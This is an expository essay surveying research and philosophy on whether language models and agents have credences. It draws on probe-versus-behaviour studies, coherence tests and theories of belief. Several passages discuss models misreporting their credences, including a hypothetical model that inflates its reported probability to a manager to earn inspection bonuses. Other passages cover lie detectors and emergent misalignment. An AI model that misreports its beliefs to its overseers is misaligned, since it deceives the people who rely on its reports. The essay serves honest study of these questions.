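An agent that stores only the products of credence and payoff can't adjust correctly when the payoffs change after the evidence has come in. Suppose one agent has credence 0.2 in a fault, and inspecting pays 9 if there is a fault and −1 if there isn't. Another agent has credence 0.4 and payoffs of 4.5 and −1.33. Both store 1.8 and 0.8. Both are then told that the payoffs are now 7 and −3. The expected gain from inspecting is 0.2 × 7 − 0.8 × 3 = −1.0 for the first agent and 0.4 × 7 − 0.6 × 3 = 1.0 for the second, so only the second should inspect. If they had kept only the products, they would have no basis for choosing differently. An agent that handles new payoffs correctly must therefore retain information about how likely a fault is, in a form it can combine with whatever payoffs it meets.

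The theorem of Richens and colleagues generalises this idea. A goal is in effect a payoff table that gives 1 for success and 0 for failure, so an agent that can pursue many goals can handle many different stakes. Their example is a maintenance robot that has to either repair a faulty machine or find an engineer and report it. To do well, the robot must choose the option that is more likely to succeed. The theorem has these conditions:

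- The environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, and the agent can get from any state to any other.
- The probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action, and doesn't change over time.
- The agent always sees the current state, and its policy is deterministic: the same history and goal always lead to the same action.
- A goal is a sequence of up to *n* sub-goals, or a choice between several such sequences, where *n* is more than 1. Each sub-goal specifies states or actions that must occur now, at the next step or eventually.
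- For every such goal, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, where δ is less than 1.

If all of these hold, the policy determines every transition probability to within the error bound given earlier.

The proof uses either-or goals, like the bets on faulty and sound machines described earlier. With 100 similar machines, the agent's first action might have to commit it to either "at most *k* will be faulty" or "more than *k* will be faulty". If each machine has a 0.2 chance of a fault, "more than 19" has a 54% chance of being right and "at most 20" has a 56% chance. An optimal agent would therefore choose "more than *k*" when *k* is 19 and "at most *k*" when *k* is 20, and the observer could infer from this switch a probability of about 0.2.

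The guarantee is weak for rare events. An agent that does half as well as possible on goals of up to 101 steps could be wrong by up to 0.02 about a transition with a probability of 0.01, so it might treat that transition as impossible. The method can still work when its conditions aren't met. Richens and colleagues trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem gave no useful bound on the error in the recovered probabilities, but the average error was still low and fell roughly in proportion to 1/√*n*.

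*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* extends the theorem to agents that choose at random, if δ is less than one half. Without that limit, an agent that knew nothing about the machines could toss a coin between "at most *k*" and "more than *k*". It would be right half the time, which is at least half as good as the best possible agent. The extension also covers environments that the agent can't fully see. The original theorem doesn't, so it doesn't apply to a hidden fault like the one in the inspection agent's machine.

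Both results concern the true probabilities, whereas a credence can be wrong. Richens and colleagues also describe a version for the agent's own model, in which the agent must do nearly as well as possible according to that model. The same procedure then recovers the model, even if it is false. But this version assumes that the agent has a model instead of proving that it does, and the observer must still supply the goals.

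The theorem also does not imply that the agent represents the probabilities separately. A table listing the right action for every history and goal would satisfy the theorem without containing an evidence state. Such a table quickly becomes impractical as *n* grows, because the number of possible goals grows doubly exponentially, and a network of limited size would do better to compute its actions from a shared set of probabilities. This is a good reason to look for an evidence state in agents that pursue many goals. But the proof uses only *n* goals, and an agent could have memorised what to do for those.

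## When a language model's internals and its behaviour disagree

An observer can ask a language model how likely something is, watch what it chooses when the answer matters, and read its activations. If the model has a credence, all three should give the same number. The model's answers and choices have to be consistent first, because otherwise there is no single number for the activations to match.

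### Fitting one degree of belief to many answers

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, treat a language model's degree of belief as a hidden number, *z*, that influences all its answers about a case. They used three kinds of case: whether a patient has chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf is secretly a werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment gave the higher average result. Nine language models each answered 16 separate questions about every case, with 500 cases of each kind. Three of the questions asked how likely the event was, as a number, a phrase or a range, and the other 13 asked for a decision.

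Twelve of the decisions formed four sets of three equivalent problems. One set was about screening a patient for a disease. In the first version, the model had to screen the patient if the chance of disease was at least 10%. In the second, it considered a bet that gained 9 points if the patient had the disease and lost 1 otherwise. In the third, it made the decision knowing that a missed case was 9 times as bad as a needless screening. These are the inspection agent's payoffs, and in all three versions acting is the better choice at any credence above 0.1.

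For each decision *j*, Smolin and Wilder assume that the probability of acting depends on *z* as follows:

$$\ln\frac{\Pr(\text{act}_j)}{1-\Pr(\text{act}_j)} = \alpha_j + \beta_j \ln\frac{z}{1-z}, \qquad \beta_j > 0$$

The model has a 50% chance of acting when the log-odds of *z* equal −α<sub>*j*</sub>/β<sub>*j*</sub>, and a larger β<sub>*j*</sub> makes this threshold sharper. If the threshold is at 0.1 and β<sub>*j*</sub> = 3, a model would act 92% of the time with a belief of 0.2 and 10% of the time with a belief of 0.05. The stated probabilities scatter around *z* itself.

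After fitting these curves, Smolin and Wilder used new cases to infer *z* from the three likelihood answers alone and predict the 13 decisions, then to infer it from the decisions and predict the likelihood answers. For the most capable models, the predictions ordered 80–95% of pairs of cases correctly and explained 60–90% of the variance. The predictions were much worse for weak models, whose choices followed the inferred belief only loosely. Adding a second hidden number didn't noticeably improve them.

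In the best models, the single stated probability achieved over 90% of the predictive performance of all the other answers combined. Weaker models stated less informative probabilities, and the wording of a decision affected these models more. For example, these models often needed a higher degree of belief to accept a bet than to act in an equivalent problem. GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest model tested, showed almost none of this.

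These results are good evidence that a strong model's answers about a case have a common source. But the decisions alone would fit equally well if every log-odds and every threshold were 0.98 higher, so the scale of *z* comes from the stated probabilities. The strongest model's fitted thresholds are close to the instructed ones, which supports that scale if the model was following its instructions.

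The degree of belief can also change between runs. When Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about a case several times, about half the variation in the models' probabilities for that case depended on which piece of reasoning preceded the probability. An observer who compares activations from one run with a decision from another may therefore find a disagreement only because the model's credence differed between the two runs.

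### What a stated probability leaves out

A language model could state a probability and then act on something else. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, test for this without assuming anything about the model's particular utilities. If the stated probability *p* is the credence behind the model's action *a*, then *p* should contain everything the model's choice reveals about the outcome θ:

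$$\Pr(\theta \mid p, a) = \Pr(\theta \mid p)$$

Suppose a model states a probability of 0.2 that each of 100 machines is faulty, then inspects 50 of them and skips the rest. If 15 of the inspected machines and 5 of the skipped ones turn out to be faulty, the stated probability was right on average. But the model chose the riskier machines to inspect, so it had information that its stated probability left out.

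Yamin and colleagues also require the model's choices to shift steadily towards the actions that suit a positive outcome as *p* rises. They prove that a model that meets both conditions behaves indistinguishably from some noisy utility maximiser whose credence is *p*.

The study gave four medical tasks to DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Scout and two versions of GPT-5 with different amounts of reasoning. The models estimated the probability of a condition and, in a separate conversation, diagnosed it, ruled it out or declined to decide. All 16 combinations of model and task failed the sufficiency test. To measure how badly they failed, the study predicted the true diagnosis from the stated probability, then added the model's action as a second predictor. This reduced the squared error by about 15% on average for Llama and 5–6% for the others. Only one combination, Llama on diagnosing the causes of fever,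 clearly failed the other test.

A model's stated probabilities can fail to match its choices even when it isn't withholding anything. This will happen if the model rounds credences of 0.17 and 0.23 to 0.2 when it reports them but acts on the exact figures. It will also happen if the model's credence varies between conversations, because its stated probability is then a noisy measurement of the credence behind its choice.

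Passing the tests also doesn't show that the number a model states is its credence. A model might report 0.4 when its credence in a fault is 0.2, and 0.6 when its credence is 0.36. If it distorts all its credences consistently like this, its reports still rise with them and contain all their information, so it passes. Yamin and colleagues acknowledge that their tests can't rule out deliberate misreporting by a sophisticated model.

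### Stated probabilities that contradict each other

Stated probabilities can also conflict with one another. A Dutch book is a set of bets that exploits such a conflict to guarantee a profit. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) asked 15 models for the probability that a stock's return the next day would fall in each combination of four ranges. In one example, a model gave probabilities of 0.4000 and 0.3833 to two neighbouring ranges but 0.8167 to the two combined. Someone who bought a $1 bet on each range and sold a $1 bet on the combination at those odds would gain 3.3 cents whatever the return, or 1.1 cents per dollar staked across the three bets.

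Andrews and Sarkar's measure of incoherence is the largest profit per dollar that a bettor could guarantee. An incoherence of 0.011 also means that the model's probabilities could be made coherent by changing each by at most 0.011. Over 100 combinations of stock and date, average incoherence ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2.

Small changes to the prompt greatly affected how coherent GPT-OSS-120B's answers were. The answers became much less coherent when the user added "my gut says the probability is around 70%", and somewhat less coherent when the user mentioned having had coffee. They became almost perfectly coherent when the model answered all 14 questions at once. But a model with all its answers in context can make them consistent with each other, so this doesn't show that it had coherent credences beforehand. Andrews and Sarkar note that coherence is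 a property of a model's responses, which may not correspond to its beliefs.

Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested another rule, known as the law of total probability. Suppose an event *X* depends on something the model has to infer, such as whether a news source is careful. The probability of *X* must then equal the average of its probabilities in each possible state *s*, weighted by how likely that state is:

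$$\Pr(X) = \sum_{s} \Pr(X \mid s)\,\Pr(s)$$

The inspection agent's credence in a rattle must be 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.45. Potash asked seven models for each of these probabilities in separate conversations, so that no answer could influence another. GPT-6.1 Sol's direct answers differed from the sum by 1.5 percentage points on average, and Claude Opus 5.5's by 1.9. Every model came close on most items that supplied all the numbers, but those items mainly test whether a model can do the calculation.

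Potash also asked some questions in three wordings, which helps distinguish contradictions from answers that vary with wording. GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the same average gap, 0.26 in log-odds. After removing the variation due to wording, Potash found a gap of 0.11 for GLM, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero, and 0.28 for Gemini. Averaging over wordings would therefore remove much of GLM's incoherence but not Gemini's. In every model, larger gaps went with less accurate answers.

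The way an observer measures confidence can produce a contradiction. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, asked a model two-step questions, then gave it the answer to the first step and asked only for the second. Its confidence should not fall, since anyone who can answer the whole question can answer its last step. When they measured confidence by how often 16 sampled answers agreed, it fell 31% of the time. As they point out, either the model's credences are incoherent or the agreement between samples doesn't measure them. When the model stated its confidence in words, that confidence fell only 4.9% of the time, mainly because the model claimed to be almost certain of everything.

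### Hidden facts in three games

Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, compared what language models say with what probes can read from their activations. They used Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B, and three games with hidden facts:

- In repeated matrix games, two players choose A or B in each round and score points from a payoff table. The hidden facts were how often the opponent chose each action and the game's Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies that neither player could improve on by changing alone.
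- In a simplified form of poker with three players and 20 numbered cards, the hidden fact was an opponent's card.
- In The Chameleon, everyone except one player knows a secret word, and each player gives a one-word clue. The hidden facts were the secret word and the identity of the player who didn't know it.

Sobotka and colleagues trained linear probes to read four facts from the activations just before each model chose its action. They also asked the models for these facts directly, and the probes were more accurate for all four. They had no trained probe for a fifth fact, the secret word, so they compared the activations with the model's own internal vectors for the candidate words. This was less accurate than asking the models directly.

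The probes learned from the true answers in many earlier games, while the models answered without such training. A probe can therefore correct a consistent error in how a model reports its credence, or an error in the credence itself. A probe trained on actual faults would correct the second kind of error for the inspection agent with the misjudged sensor. Sobotka and colleagues use "belief" for the most accurate estimate a linear probe can recover, and don't assume the model acts on it.

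For the matrix games, the researchers used the estimate of the opponent's strategy decoded from the model's internal states to calculate the action with the highest expected payoff. This action would have earned more than the model's own play in about 95% of games. For Llama, it would have achieved 96.2% of the improvement possible with knowledge of the opponent's real strategy.

The 95% includes very small gains. The researchers compared the calculated action with the model's probabilities for both actions, so even a model that chose the better action 99% of the time could still improve slightly. But the calculated action also had a higher average payoff than the model's single most likely action.

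The decoded beliefs became less reliable as the games went on. When the opponent was one of two known types, each of the opponent's actions should have shifted the log-odds between the types by a fixed amount, just as each rattle adds 0.81 to the inspection agent's log-odds. Llama's decoded log-odds moved by about the right amount early in the game but too little later. By round 10, the correlation between the decoded and correct changes was less than half its initial value.

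### A model that always said yes

In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) describe a more extreme gap. They gave Qwen3-0.6B, a very small language model, a list of premises and a possible conclusion, and asked whether the conclusion followed. Half of the 1,200 conclusions followed, and the rest differed from a valid conclusion by one edit, such as an added "not". The model answered "YES" every time, so it was right half the time.

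A linear probe on its activations had an AUC (another name for AUROC) of 0.964 on kinds of argument left out of its training. The researchers then looked at the last quantity the network computes before it answers. It gives "YES" and "NO" a score each, and when it has to choose between them it answers "YES" if the margin, *m*, is positive:

$$m = \text{score}(\text{YES}) - \text{score}(\text{NO}) > 0$$

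The margin was usually larger for valid conclusions than for invalid ones, and alone it had an AUC of 0.887. But it was positive for all 1,200 conclusions, with an average 4.6 standard deviations above zero. Villuri and colleagues replaced the rule's threshold of zero with one of about 2.9, fitted on other kinds of argument, which raised accuracy from 50% to 81%.

Someone who saw only the answers might have concluded that the model couldn't recognise a valid argument, or might have explained the answers by its utilities. An agent that minded rejecting a valid conclusion much more than accepting an invalid one would say yes even when its credence was very low. The margins show that most of the information reached the point where the model chose its answer.

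### Telling the explanations apart

A gap between a probe and a model's behaviour has at least five possible explanations, and each calls for a different control.

| Explanation | Control |
|---|---|
| The probe does the inference itself | Fit a similar probe to the raw input or to the text alone |
| The question was a poor one | Reword it, add examples, or correct the scale of the answers |
| The model has the information but doesn't use it | Edit the state and see whether behaviour changes |
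| The step from belief to action is faulty | Compare the model's choices with the best choice given its own stated belief |
| The model is concealing what it believes | Change its reason to mislead, and nothing else |

Sobotka and colleagues trained a linear predictor on the moves, payoffs and other information in the prompt. It did no better than chance at finding the Nash equilibrium or the opponent's type, so the probes for those facts were relying on computation the model had done. But the predictor was almost as good as the probe at finding the opponent's strategy, because that strategy is roughly how often the opponent has chosen each action so far. The probe may simply have computed this frequency itself. The payoff comparison used the opponent's strategy, so the 95% figure doesn't establish that the model had worked out the estimate that would have helped it.

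Villuri and colleagues tested how much a probe could learn without the model's reasoning. Using a text encoder's summary, it reached an AUC of only 0.64. But a probe on the model's own activations still reached 0.82 when the prompt contained the conclusion without its premises. Much of its success therefore came from detecting implausible sentences. The clearest evidence of reasoning comes from conclusions that swapped who did what to whom, on which the probe scored 0.59 without the premises and 0.92 with them. In another task, the model had to check where an ant ended up after several moves, and the conclusion alone gave no clue to whether it was true. The probe scored only 0.58 on long paths, so the method doesn't always find hidden knowledge.

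A poor question accounts for most of the gap in the yes-or-no study. Putting four worked examples before each question moved the average margin almost to zero and raised accuracy to 81.4%, about the same as with the new threshold. Qwen3-8B, a larger model, had a different problem. When it could write freely, 113 of its 1,200 replies contained neither "YES" nor "NO", and it was less accurate than a model half its size. With the fitted threshold, it was right 94.2% of the time. Its probe beat its margin by only 0.008, compared with 0.076 for the smallest model.

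In the games, the probes kept their advantage when the researchers changed the labels, reordered the information, or presented the matrix games as business decisions, so an unlucky choice of words is unlikely to explain it. But Villuri and colleagues corrected the scale of the models' answers and Sobotka and colleagues didn't, so the latter can't say how much of the advantage a similar correction would have removed.

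Steering gives some evidence that the models made little use of the information the probes decoded. In the matrix games, Sobotka and colleagues steered the activations towards a belief that the opponent was using a different strategy. In around 70% of trials, compared with 50% expected by chance, the model's choices moved closer to those it made against an opponent who actually used that strategy. In poker, steering gpt-oss towards a belief that its opponent held a stronger card did no better than chance. Steering also failed in The Chameleon, but this is weak evidence about the model because the steering used the same untrained word vectors that had performed poorly as a readout.

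A weak steering effect can mean that the model does not use the information, or that its decision depends on a richer internal state that the probe's direction only partly captures. Tracing the information through the layers showed that the hidden facts were still readable where the model formed its action, so the information had not disappeared before the decision. The models may also sometimes have chosen well without relying on a representation of these facts. Llama made the best choice 94% of the time in the version of the game where the opponent's type was hardest to decode, perhaps because it responded directly to the opponent's past moves.

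The evidence for a faulty step from belief to action is stronger because it doesn't depend on a probe. The models would also have earned more by choosing the best action given the beliefs they stated. Part of the problem was a preference for the letter A. When A was the better action, Llama often gave it a probability above 0.9, but when B was better, it gave B lower probabilities that varied widely. Swapping the order of the options showed that the bias followed the letter, not its position. Telling the models what the probes had decoded changed their choices considerably but didn't consistently improve their payoffs.

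More capable models may have less trouble acting on their stated beliefs. Doing so would have improved GPT-5.4 mini's payoff in only 8.5% of two-action games, but in 28.1% of three-action games.

This comparison assumes that the model's utilities are the points in the table. According to the prompt, both players want to maximise their points, but a model whose utilities also depended on its opponent's score could hold the same beliefs and reasonably choose differently. The preference for A is harder to explain this way, since neither player's score depends on a letter. Stated preferences can also fail to guide behaviour. In Zhou and Ackerman's experiments, models worked no harder for outcomes they had said they preferred.

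None of these studies provides evidence of deliberate concealment. Villuri and colleagues call information "concealed" if a probe can read it but the margin misses it, whatever the reason. They also found that their small model already answered "YES" to almost everything before it was trained to follow instructions, so that training didn't create the bias, and explaining it doesn't require an intention to mislead. But neither their study nor the games study varied the models' reasons for answering honestly, so they can't rule out deliberate concealment in general.

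A direct test would change only what the model stands to gain from a false report. Suppose the inspection agent is a language model that reports its credence to a manager, who orders an inspection if the reported figure is above 0.5. In some runs, but not others, the model earns a bonus for every inspection. If its evidence state stays at a credence of 0.2 while its report rises to 0.6 with the bonus, the model is misreporting. If both rise, the bonus has changed the belief as well as the report, as in the active inference agents whose preferences influence their beliefs. The observer would have to identify the evidence state without using the model's reports, and check that this state still affects the model's actions when nobody asks for its credence.

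## Which reading counts as the agent's own attitude

If a language model reports a credence of 0.6 while its evidence state stays at 0.2, an observer will probably call 0.2 its belief and 0.6 a misreport. The observer is assuming that a state inside the model can be its belief. Philosophers disagree about what makes it correct to attribute a belief to such a state, and their theories sometimes imply different credences for the same agent, or none at all.

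### What makes an attribution correct

According to interpretationism, a system has beliefs and desires if and only if the hypothesis that it has them explains its behaviour well. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2024) defines the view this way and points out that very simple creatures could qualify. Davidson held that there is nothing more to a speaker's beliefs than a fully informed interpreter could learn. For Daniel Dennett, a system whose behaviour we can predict well by treating it as a rational agent is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer". *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) adds that Dennett can exclude thermometers by requiring that the attitudes explain the system better than treating it as a physical object or an artefact would.

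The best argument for this view relies on Dennett's account of what makes a pattern real, which Keeling and Street (2026) explain in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*. On this account, data contain a pattern if we can describe them more briefly than by listing every detail. If attributing beliefs and desires to a system gives us a short description that lets us predict its behavior accurately, then those beliefs and desires are real patterns in what it does. Keeling and Street refer to Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman (2025) for a related view.

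Dispositionalists identify a belief with a set of tendencies across actual and possible circumstances. In Robert Stalnaker's version, someone who believes a machine is faulty is disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy their desires if it were faulty and their other beliefs were true. Many versions also include tendencies to form other mental states. Eric Schwitzgebel adds tendencies to have conscious experiences, and treats a system with only some of the usual tendencies as a borderline believer. Apart from the addition of conscious experiences, dispositionalism is close to interpretationism, and neither requires the agent to have any particular internal structure.

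Representationalists hold that a belief is an internal state that represents something and helps to cause what the agent does. This explains how two agents could do the same thing for different reasons, with only one of them acting because it represents a fault. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein check language models against several theories of representation and find strong evidence that the models represent the world. They are less sure that the models have beliefs and desires, which also require stable dispositions to act. They found the models' behaviour in games suggestive but not decisive.

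Lewis is mostly an interpretationist, since he holds that the correct attitudes for Karl, the person being interpreted, are the ones that best satisfy Lewis's principles of interpretation. However, the interpreter may also use facts about Karl's internal states.

Herrmann and Levinstein take a pragmatic view. They accept that many theories of belief don't require internal representations, but they look for such representations in language models because the behavioural evidence is thin and researchers have excellent access to the models' internals. They call a state belief-like if it is fruitful to do so, which means that it must play the right role in the model and that observers must be able to measure it. This would be a strange theory of what beliefs are, since it excludes a state that plays the role perfectly but that nobody can decode, though it is a sensible standard for measuring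 them. Their point about thin evidence has become weaker since 2024, when they wrote that language models don't plan for the long term. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini discuss agents that are built around language models and can observe, remember and plan, and these agents provide much more behaviour to interpret.

### A giant lookup table

Suppose someone replaces the inspection agent with a table. It has a row for every sequence of rattles and silences over up to 30 mornings with the same machine, under each of 100 sets of payoffs, about 215 billion rows in all. Each row contains "inspect" or "skip", whichever the original agent would have done. A device records the readings as they come in, finds the matching row and follows it.

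An interpretationist would say that the device has the original agent's credences and utilities. Its rows take up about 27 gigabytes even at one bit each, but an observer can predict all of them from the payoffs, four other numbers (the starting credence, the two rattle rates and the nightly risk of a fault), Bayes's rule and the rule of maximising expected utility. A dispositionalist like Stalnaker would agree, at least for the first 30 mornings, after which the device has no rows left. If the profile also includes conscious experience, as Schwitzgebel thinks, and the device has none, it is at best a borderline case of having these attitudes.

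A representationalist would deny that the device has a credence in a fault, because nothing in it represents how likely a fault is. Changing a silence to a rattle in its record may make it inspect, but the record represents only the readings, and two histories that should lead to the same credence lead to different rows. Herrmann and Levinstein's standards would probably exclude the device too, because a decoder could get credences from the record only by doing the Bayesian calculation itself.

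An interpretationist still has a good reason to open the device, because its internals are evidence about untested behaviour. Someone who has watched it for a month at an inspection cost of 1 doesn't know what it would do at a cost of 5, but could find out by reading the unused rows. If they instead found a network that followed the ratio rule described earlier, they could predict that it would inspect too often at the higher cost. The original agent's credences would then predict the network's behaviour less well than they had seemed to. An interpretationist who knew what an agent would do in every possible situation would no longer need to examine its internals to determine its credences and utilities, but a representationalist still would.

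The table also makes it harder to say which credence the device has. Its choices fit a credence of 0.2 after the first rattle as well as they fit the rival interpretation's 0.4. An interpretationist could prefer 0.2 because it lets the agent treat the risk of a new fault as the same every night, and Lewis's Principle of Charity favors the more reasonable interpretation. *Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?* argues that even such principles may allow several incompatible sets of attitudes, so that what appears in a thought log depends partly on the interpreter's choices. A representationalist could point to the 0.2 stored in the hand-coded agent, but the table stores no such number.

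### A credence that does nothing

Suppose the inspection agent is a trained network whose designer misjudged the sensor, as in the earlier example. After a rattle, the network acts on a credence of 0.2 in a fault, although the real chance is 0.125. A probe reads 0.125 from one of the network's internal states. Changing this state never affects what the network does, and the observer has ruled out a backup copy.

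The idle state is more accurate than the credence that fits the network's choices, but none of these accounts would count it as the network's credence. If an inspection costs 1.5, the network inspects, which is the best choice at a credence of 0.2 but a mistake at 0.125. An interpretationist would therefore attribute 0.2 and ignore the idle state. A representationalist would reject the idle state because it fails the philosopher Jerry Fodor's condition that representations must have real causal powers. Goldstein and Levinstein use this condition to explain why researchers had to edit the Othello network as well as probe it. The idle state also fails Herrmann and Levinstein's use standard.

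The accounts still disagree about whether the network has a credence of 0.2. The interpretationist has already attributed that credence to it, but the representationalist will do so only if some other state encodes the 0.2 and helps to cause the inspections.

A dispositionalist would also ask whether the idle state is really idle. If the network could answer questions, and this state would make it reply "0.125", the state would have one of the usual effects of a belief but not the others. On a view like Schwitzgebel's, the network might then be a borderline case, with neither number fully its credence. The observer should therefore test the state's effects on reports as well as on inspections.

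*Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* considers a method that suits representationalists, which classifies an internal state as a belief, desire or intention if it meets the functional conditions for that attitude and neither of the others. It argues that the method still needs behavioural evidence. The idle state illustrates why, since measuring its accuracy could not have shown that it did nothing.

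### The weights, the conversation or the character

With a language model, the observer also has to decide whether an attitude belongs to the weights or to a particular conversation. Suppose one set of weights runs two conversations about the same machine. One reports that the machine rattles and the other that it is silent, so the decoded credences that it is faulty are 0.2 and 0.02. If both credences belong to the weights, the weights hold contradictory credences at the same time. It is more natural to assign each credence to its own conversation, and to assign to the weights only what the conversations share, such as a credence about how often faulty machines rattle.

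Chalmers defends a view of this kind in the abstract of a Simons Foundation talk, *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*. He argues that we talk to a virtual entity tied to the memory of a conversation, rather than to the abstract model or the hardware. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* compares this entity to an online shopping cart, which persists even though many computers around the world take turns running it. A commenter on pauldfr's blog, apparently Simon Goldstein, similarly suggests that talk of personas comes from a misguided search for one set of beliefs and desires that belongs to the whole model.

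The philosopher Jonathan Birch thinks that the lasting companion a user seems to be talking to is an illusion, though he allows that a model might have momentary mental states. As Keeling and Street recount, he points out that a data centre in Vancouver might process one step of a conversation, and others in Virginia and Texas the next two. Keeling and Street reply that the companion is a character that exists in the conversation, not inside any one model, so it can persist while the hardware changes.

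Keeling and Street test their view against a game of Dungeons and Dragons in which Roberta plays a ruthless queen. Other players can predict the queen's moves by attributing beliefs and desires to her. But they can do equally well by attributing them to Roberta, who wants to keep the game going and has beliefs about how the queen behaves. Roberta's own attitudes also explain what happens when she steps out of the role, so there is no need to attribute a separate mind to the queen. Keeling and Street argue that a language model is different because there is no player like Roberta behind the character. They cite evidence that, outside conversations between a user and an assistant, trained models produce output that psychological explanations don't fit.

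*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) also notes that models lack a single character of their own, but concludes more sceptically that a model's conduct in a fictional scenario may reveal nothing fundamental about the model. An actor playing a character who locks up dissidents likewise reveals nothing fundamental about their own desires.

Characters also make activations harder to interpret. Anthropic describes a model continuing a story in which Linda asks David for a job reference without knowing that he wants the same job. To write the next line well, the model has to keep track of what Linda believes, what David wants and what the author intends. A probe might pick up any of these, but only some would be attitudes of the character the model itself is playing.

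### Characters with false beliefs

In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Benjamin Sturgeon, David Africa and Sid Black tested whether a model's internal representation of what is true changes when it plays a character with false beliefs. They had Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 3 8B play 15 characters, ten of them historical figures such as Darwin and the rest typical people of past eras. For each character, they wrote 120 false statements that the character would have believed (for Darwin, that a "luminiferous aether" carries light) and 120 on the same topics that the character would have rejected. They trained truth probes on 800 true and 800 false statements, and scaled the scores so that false statements averaged 0 and true ones averaged 1.

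A prompt made Llama identify itself as the character every time, and its opinions scored 59 out of 100 for how typical they were of the character. After fine-tuning on 300 answers written in character, Llama identified itself as the character 98% of the time and its opinions scored 87. But the fine-tuning raised the truth scores of the character's false beliefs by only 0.05.

The researchers also tried a deeper form of character training, which teaches the model a written description of the character's outlook and then trains it on self-descriptions in the character's voice. For comparison, they studied emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples, such as harmful medical advice, makes a model broadly malicious. To measure how committed each Llama model was, they wrote a false claim into its reply, then either challenged the claim ("Are you sure? Many experts disagree.")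 or asked a question whose answer depended on it.

| Training | Rise in truth score | Defended the claim | Reasoned from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 answers in character | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Character training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The last row isn't strictly comparable with the others because its truth scores are for different statements, which deny historical atrocities or endorse people who committed them. The scores for these statements changed the most.

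Prompting led the model to defend the character's beliefs even less often than fine-tuning did, but it did affect the activations. Both methods lowered scores more for falsehoods the character would have rejected than for falsehoods the character would have believed. The difference was 0.86 for prompting and 0.93 for fine-tuning, and it had the same sign for all 15 characters. These figures are on a different scale from those in the table and can't be compared with them.

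The scores are not credences. The characters' false beliefs averaged about 0.38 before the model played anyone and 0.43 after fine-tuning. These statements scored well above ordinary falsehoods, probably because they sound plausible. The researchers acknowledge that their probes may track something like coherence or likelihood instead of belief. The scores do have some connection to behaviour, since the model defended about 7% of claims that scored one standard deviation below the average and 27% of those that scored one above.

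Most accounts would lead to the same conclusion about prompting and light fine-tuning. The truth scores barely rise, so a representationalist has little reason to say that the model has come to believe in the aether. An interpretationist shouldn't attribute a firm belief to the character either, because the model usually gives up the claim when challenged, often while still speaking as the character.

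Character training is harder to classify. The model defends and reasons from most of the character's false beliefs, so an interpretationist could say that the character holds them. But the truth scores of these beliefs rise by only 0.12 and remain well below those of ordinary truths. A representationalist could conclude that the model is still mostly pretending, or that its beliefs now take a form that the probe detects poorly. The trained model's rate of denying modern truths that the character's era had rejected was 37.5 percentage points higher than the original model's, which is some evidence that the change goes beyond pretence.

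These results weaken Keeling and Street's case that nothing stands behind the character. Something in the model seems to distinguish true from false in much the same way whichever character it is playing, just as Roberta's knowledge of the real world stays the same whatever the queen believes. The best explanation of what a character says may therefore have to mention facts that the character would deny, although this doesn't amount to a second mind with its own desires. Von Klinski and colleagues found that many lie detectors fail on models that play characters with false beliefs, perhaps partly because a detector that compares statements with what the model itself represents as true would classify Darwin as lying when he sincerely says something false.

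Preferences seem to follow the character more closely than credences do, since an evil persona reversed Gemma's ratings of harmful and harmless tasks in Gilg and colleagues' experiments. A prompted character may therefore have its own utilities but rely largely on the model's credences. This is only a hypothesis, because the two studies used different models and nobody seems to have measured credences and utilities in the same conversation.

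An agent built around a language model can also keep its attitudes in plain text. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini describe agents in a simulated town called Smallville, each with a file of memories and goals. One agent's file included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party, and the agent invited other residents and asked what activities they would like. The sentence in the file helps cause this behaviour, so it is a good candidate for the agent's desire on any of the three accounts. The sentence belongs to the agent as a whole, and an observer who searched only the model's weights would not find it.

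### Whether belief and desire are the right categories

All these accounts use categories that people developed to describe one another. The philosophers Patricia and Paul Churchland have long argued that belief and desire are crude terms from everyday psychology, and the objection is stronger for systems so unlike humans. Goldstein and Levinstein mention that there may be no fact about how our existing concepts apply to language models.

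Chalmers replies that we can change the categories and keep the general approach. We can widen them so that even a thermostat has a goal, or divide them into more precise kinds. He thinks several notions are close to belief, so some disputes about which one is really belief are partly verbal. On this view, the lookup table has a credence in the interpretationist's sense but not in the representationalist's, and an observer can report both facts.

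He accepts that an account of a system's algorithm often predicts its behaviour better than an account of its attitudes. But the algorithmic account may be too complicated for people to follow, may not explain why the system acted, and may leave out what different systems have in common. An observer who knows that two agents both have credence 0.2 and the same payoffs can expect the same choice from each, even if one is a table and the other a network.

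Chalmers uses the term "quasi-belief" for a state that works like a belief, without deciding whether it is one. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, thinks that philosophers must eventually decide. Whether this is necessary depends on the purpose. Someone predicting when the inspection agent will inspect can use quasi-beliefs indefinitely, but someone trying to find out whether frustrating an agent's desires would harm it may need to know whether those desires are genuine.

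An agent can also meet wider definitions without having separate states for what is likely and what is good. Chalmers suggests that any believer must roughly do what it believes will bring about what it desires. An agent that stores only products of credence and payoff behaves this way, but it may be better described as having a single kind of state that combines likelihood and value.
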